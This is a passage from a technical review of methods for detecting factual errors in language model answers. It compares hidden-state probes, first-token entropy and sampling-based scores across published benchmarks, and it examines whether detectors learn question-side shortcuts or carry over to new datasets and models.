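| SelfCheckGPT | Sampled answers | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

For each of the four models, the best detector that uses hidden states beats the best one that does not by four to seven points. But some other methods based on internal signals scored only 0.55 to 0.62, so access to a model's internals does not guarantee a good detector. SAPLMA, the oldest of the hidden-state probes, has the best average across the models. MIND comes within a point of it, even though it is trained without correctness labels.

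Surprisingly, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.810 on Llama-3.1-8B, while semantic entropy itself, which they are trained to predict, scored 0.625. The benchmark estimated the entropy from only five samples, and a probe trained on many questions can average out some of the resulting noise. This probably does not explain a gap of 18 points, and differences in how the benchmark implemented the two methods may have contributed.

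The benchmark provides little evidence about early detection, because it averages hidden states over the answer's tokens. Some of its question-answering datasets also supply a passage or a list of options, unlike closed-book questions.

SAPLMA's good results fit the claim in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) that complicated probes are mostly unnecessary. Across three models and three datasets, a plain logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs clearly beat it. Most of the signal lay in the difference between the average hidden state for false responses and the average for true ones. A score based on that direction alone reached an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction reduced detection to chance.

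Lee and colleagues, though, used ready-made pairs of true and false responses, not the models' own answers. This probably made detection easier and may explain why simple probes were enough. Mrykhin and Malykh's inserted vectors clearly outperformed a linear probe on text the model itself had written.

### What internal access adds

Some companies give customers the probabilities of the tokens that their models produce, but not the hidden states. It is therefore useful to know how far the probabilities alone can go. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a score that needs no training:

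$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

$H$ is the entropy over the $K = 100$ most probable tokens at the start of the answer, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. The score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. It was compared with a method that samples ten more answers and measures how many agree in meaning with the original. On PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models of seven or eight billion parameters, the first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820 and the sampling method 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six model-dataset pairs, so the two methods seem about equally good. The first-token score takes about an eleventh as much computation to generate.

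On TriviaQA alone, the score averaged 0.76, compared with the 0.66 that Snyder and colleagues got from softmax probabilities. The newer models may explain some of the difference, but the choice of token probably matters too. Gabriel and Wang skip spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:" and measure the first token with real content. The 2024 classifiers used the first token of any kind, which was often a newline. Waiting for a token with content delays the warning slightly, because the model has to produce any skipped tokens first.

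Obeso and colleagues compared detectors based on token probabilities and on hidden states, using TriviaQA. On Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the answer's tokens did slightly better than a linear probe on the hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.92. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe did better, with 0.95 against 0.84. Entropy cannot flag errors that a model makes with high confidence, and such errors may be a larger share of a larger model's mistakes.

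A stricter test is whether hidden states still improve the prediction when added to everything available outside the model. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. Their baseline combined the text of the prompt and the answer with token probabilities, agreement among samples and other features. They then added the score of a probe that reads the hidden states of the answer's tokens.

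Both tasks came from cybersecurity. One was a multiple-choice test. The other was open-ended, and the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. An answer there counted as an error only if it contained a number that does not exist in the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong technique or weakness passed.

| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Baseline with hidden states |
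|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

Hidden states added 0.004 to the AUROC for Llama on open recall and 0.039 on multiple choice. The paper also reports a gain of 0.004 for Qwen on open recall, but with an improved way of reading the hidden states; the standard method in the table added less than 0.002. The baseline on open recall was already close to perfect, which left less room for improvement. For Qwen, the invented numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, presumably because the model kept producing the same ones. The standard method closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on open recall and 16% or 17% on multiple choice.

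On multiple choice, hidden states alone did slightly better than the entire baseline. A developer who already has the hidden states could therefore skip the extra sampling and lose only about two points compared with the full combination. The trade-off could be different for general factual questions, such as who founded a company, because neither task resembles them.

Early detectors are compared with weaker alternatives, because most of that baseline is not available until the model has answered. One alternative is to ask the model how confident it is before it answers. In Miftakhova and Zaytsev's results on Natural Questions, this had an average AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.73 for their best early probe. The softmax probabilities are also available before the model answers, but they did worse than the last-layer vectors in the 2024 experiments. A stronger alternative is to use the wording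 of the question, which may show that it is a kind the model usually gets wrong.

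## Whether the signal carries over to new questions, and what it measures

Snyder and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each topic and tested it only on other questions from the same dataset. They conclude that the ability to identify hallucinations "persists across different topics", which here means that a developer could probably repeat the method on a new topic after labelling several thousand answers. They didn't test whether a detector trained on capitals would also catch errors about company founders. This matters because users also ask about topics outside the training data.

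A detector can also score well without learning anything about the model. Some questions are hard for almost any model, and a reader can often tell which from the topic or wording. These cues raise a detector's score on familiar data but may be useless on new data.

### The pooled classifier

Snyder and colleagues' highest AUROC, 0.82, came from a classifier trained on all four datasets together, using Falcon-40B's fully-connected activations. The classifiers trained on individual datasets scored between 0.70 and 0.76. The higher score doesn't establish that the combined classifier is a general detector, because a classifier can score well on a mixed test set partly by recognising which dataset a question comes from. Falcon-40B is wrong far more often on Birth Place than on TriviaQA, so a detector that rates every Birth Place question as riskier than every TriviaQA question will correctly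 order most pairs made up of a right answer from one dataset and a wrong answer from the other, even if it can't tell right birthplace answers from wrong ones.

The paper's tables make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose a detector gives each question the error rate $e_d$ of its dataset $d$ as a risk score. If $w_d$ is the share of all wrong answers that come from dataset $d$, and $r_d$ is the share of all right answers, then

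$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_{e_d > e_{d'}} w_d\, r_{d'} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_d w_d\, r_d$$

The second sum covers pairs from the same dataset, which always tie. For Falcon-40B, the two terms are about 0.67 and about 0.10, which add up to 0.77. The table compares this calculation with the classifiers that use fully-connected activations. The calculation assumes that the datasets were pooled at full size, and a different mixture would change the table's first column.

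| | Dataset error rate only | Pooled classifier | Average of separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| OpenLLaMA-13B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| OPT-30B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The pooled classifier does no better than the error rates alone for Falcon-7B, but it does 5 to 11 points better for the other models, so for them it must use information beyond the error rates. Still, its lead over the separate classifiers is not evidence that it detects hallucinations within a dataset any better than they do.

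A pooled classifier doesn't always learn the shortcut. The one using Falcon-40B's softmax probabilities scored 0.62, well below 0.77. When the first token is a newline, its probabilities may contain little information about the topic.

A model's last-layer activations can reveal which type of task it was given, so a detector's score on a mixed benchmark may partly reflect differences between tasks. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a benchmark that mixes question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's data-to-text outputs, but in only about half of its other outputs. A rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, scored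 0.73 on the whole benchmark but only 0.40 to 0.64 on the individual tasks. A linear probe on the last token's last-layer activations identified the data-to-text prompts perfectly.

### How much the question alone reveals

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that question-side information also inflates detectors' scores within a single dataset. They start from the premise that the hidden state at the end of a question contains both question-side information, such as the topic, and model-side information, such as whether this model has learned the fact. A detector shows that the model is aware of its own knowledge only to the extent that it uses model-side information.

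Their second premise is that question-side information predicts errors well in common datasets. In ParaRel, a set of factual prompts from 31 domains, the only correct answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A detector can learn that answers about fields of work usually count as wrong. Accuracy also varies with the type of question. On the Mintaka dataset, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of questions that asked for a number.

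The third premise is that a small text encoder can stand in for the question-side part. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from the vectors produced by Sentence-BERT, a 22.7-million-parameter model that turns a sentence into a vector. They assume that Sentence-BERT can represent a question's topic and type but contains little factual knowledge, and that this knowledge is unrelated to Llama-3-8B's. If so, any success the classifier has must come from the question.

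Finally, they assume that the two contributions add up:

$$A(\text{model side}) \approx A(\text{probe}) - A(\text{encoder})$$

Here $A$ is a score such as AUROC. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. "Explain" is a set of requests for longer answers, such as an explanation of who Simone Biles is. The Mintaka test with new domains also leaves out yes/no and numerical questions.

| | Encoder | Probe | Difference |
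|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new domains | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, the encoder scores 33 points above chance and the probe scores 39 points above. The question alone could therefore account for about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance. On Mintaka, it could account for about three-fifths.

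When the ParaRel test questions come from new domains, the probe's score falls from 0.89 to 0.70, but the encoder's score falls further, and the probe's lead doubles. This suggests that the probe loses mostly knowledge about topics and keeps some information about the model. On Explain, the lead shrinks, so this pattern may not hold for long answers.

Token probabilities sometimes carried over better. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word, so that the first token would be part of the answer rather than an opening such as "The". With this instruction, a score based on the highest first-token probabilities reached 0.73 on ParaRel's new domains, compared with 0.60 without it. Combining the probabilities with the probe gave 0.76. A similar prompt might have helped Snyder and colleagues' softmax classifiers, although base models follow instructions less reliably.

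The subtraction is the weakest step in the argument, because question-side and model-side information overlap. Most models know little about an obscure village, so the village's obscurity and a model's failure to recognise it predict much the same errors. The subtraction attributes all the shared information to the question. Seo and colleagues present their measure as a special case of Shapley analysis, a way of dividing credit between factors. A full Shapley value would average what model-side information adds on its own and what it adds when question-side information is already included, but they estimate only the second. The result of the subtraction is a reasonable estimate of what access to the model adds, but it probably understates how much the model's internal state reveals.

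A detector that relies on question difficulty can still be useful. If a model gets nearly all birthplaces wrong, a warning based on the topic would alert its users. But the warning couldn't pick out the few correct answers, and a developer could produce it without reading any hidden states.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the 2024 experiments. Seo and colleagues cite Snyder and colleagues among those who reported AUROCs above 0.80 "using these datasets", but the 2024 questions came from T-REx and TriviaQA, neither of which Seo and colleagues tested. ParaRel mixes 31 domains, while all the questions in Capitals share one topic and one template, so an encoder could use only the place name to tell them apart.

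A classifier could still learn from the names in the questions, by telling the names of countries from those of districts. T-REx has 12,948 capital relationships and the world has only about 200 countries, so most of the capital questions must be about regions, districts and former states. Running the encoder on the T-REx questions would show how much the names help.

On Birth Place, a detector could use a different shortcut for the Falcon models, because 18% of their responses start with "where", presumably repeating the question. Even if all of these responses were wrong, recognising them alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.60 for Falcon-40B, far below the result for self-attention.

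*FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares a probe with a simple measure of fame, the number of Wikipedia page views for the question's subject. The probe reads the hidden state of the question's last token, usually at a middle layer. On PopQA, it had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 across four models, while page views, which require no access to the model, scored 0.68 to 0.79. The probe therefore detects more than fame. Some of its lead may still come from information about the question, because PopQA contains several types of question and page views don't distinguish between them. On Natural Questions, which real users wrote, the probe scored only 0.69 to 0.72. The greater variety of questions may leave fewer shortcuts, but the probe also had only about 250 questions to learn from.

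### Tests on new datasets

Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression on the activations fell from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD, and SAPLMA, the probe from 2023, fell from 0.75 to 0.55. The logistic regression's 0.80 came partly from differences between tasks, since it scored only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, but it still lost almost all of its ability to detect errors on SQuAD. However, these models were given documents, and an answer could be a hallucination because it contradicted the document. The activations behind such an error may differ from those behind a failure to recall a fact.

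Preiß's master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), tested whether probes trained on one of three benchmarks worked on the other two. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether supplied answers contained false facts, and the probes were trained to flag its wrong judgements. The last-layer probes, which most resemble those of Snyder and colleagues, averaged an F1 score of 0.68 on the benchmark they were trained on and 0.43 on the other two. Middle-layer probes did about the same, averaging 0.66 and 0.44.

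F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the probe flags). Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold and the base rate. If half the judgements were wrong, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67. A probe's F1 can also fall because its scores are generally lower on a new benchmark, even if it still ranks the cases well. The drop in F1 shows that a developer can't reuse such a probe with its old threshold, but it doesn't show how much of the signal is lost.

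In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report better transfer with a detector that doesn't use the hidden states directly. For each layer, they compare two distributions over the tokens in the context. One shows which tokens the attention part weights most, and the other shows which tokens' hidden states the layer's update points towards. A small divergence suggests that the layer mainly moved information between tokens, while a large one suggests that the feed-forward part contributed more. Averaging the divergence over tokens gives one number per layer. A classifier with only a few dozen inputs has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of a dataset than one with thousands.

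On Gemma-2-9B, this probe had an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every dataset it had not been trained on. Its AUROC fell by an average of 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for semantic entropy probes. The results for two other models were less consistent, especially when the test set was TriviaQA, the only one of the four datasets that Snyder and colleagues also used.

| Training data, tested on TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
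|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| HaluEval | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The paper's text puts all the transfer results for these models above 0.6, but two of the Llama-3 figures are lower. Some of the best transfer results are between HotpotQA and HaluEval, which took its questions from HotpotQA, so they hardly test the probe on new questions. On Llama-3, the probe trained on HotpotQA even scored slightly higher on HaluEval (0.78) than the one trained on HaluEval itself (0.76). The ICR probe uses the finished answer, and a detector limited to the question might transfer less well.

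### Tests on other models and prompts

Wang and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. Applied directly, it did badly. This is unsurprising, because two models can represent the same information in different directions of their hidden states. They then adapted the probe using the second model's hidden states for the same training questions, but without labelling any of its answers. The probe first turns each hidden state into a shorter vector $z$, and training minimises

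$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lVert \bar{z}_1 - \bar{z}_2 \rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error on the first model's labelled answers. The second is a penalty that pushes the probe to represent both models' questions in the same way. In the linear version, which tended to work best, the penalty is the squared distance between the two models' average vectors. After adaptation, the probe worked well on the second model, particularly when the two models were similar in size.

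This saves labelling, but it is weak evidence that the probe detects what a particular model knows. All the labels come from the first model, so the method can succeed only to the extent that both models fail on the same questions, which they often do. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three models each question six times and counted the answer as known if all six responses were right. For a pair of models, the answers that both knew made up about 82% of those that at least one knew on TriviaQA, and about 64% on Natural Questions. Information about the question alone would therefore transfer between models too.

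Simhi and colleagues also studied errors that are much more specific to individual models. They took questions that a model reliably answered correctly and changed the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful or by imitating a hesitant user. The models then answered 4% to 14% of these questions incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but the Arctic fox when told to be accurate. Two models rarely made the same errors, with an overlap of only 9% to 16% even on questions that both could answer.

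The performance of a linear probe trained to detect hallucinations under one kind of prompt fell by less than 5% when it was tested under another. The model had the knowledge to answer every test question, so topic difficulty can explain less of the result. This makes the result good evidence that the signal reflects something about the model. But the questions still came from the same dataset, and the probe read the last token of the answer, so the test doesn't show whether a detector would work on new topics or give an early warning.

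Wang and colleagues ran the test closest to everyday use. They trained probes on PopQA and another set of template questions, then let 22 volunteers ask whatever they liked. The volunteers rated 71% of the 680 predictions as correct and 19% as wrong, and the system marked the other 10% as unsure. Of the predictions not marked unsure, 79% were rated correct. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models answered these questions correctly, so we can't tell how much better this is than always making the same prediction.

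Many of the mistakes involved recurring events. In one case the probe predicted that the model would correctly name the winner of the 2016 Turing Award, a major prize in computer science. The model named Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who won it for 2018, instead of Tim Berners-Lee. A probe that mainly detects whether a subject is familiar would make this kind of mistake, because the award was evidently familiar to the model even though it got the 2016 winner wrong.
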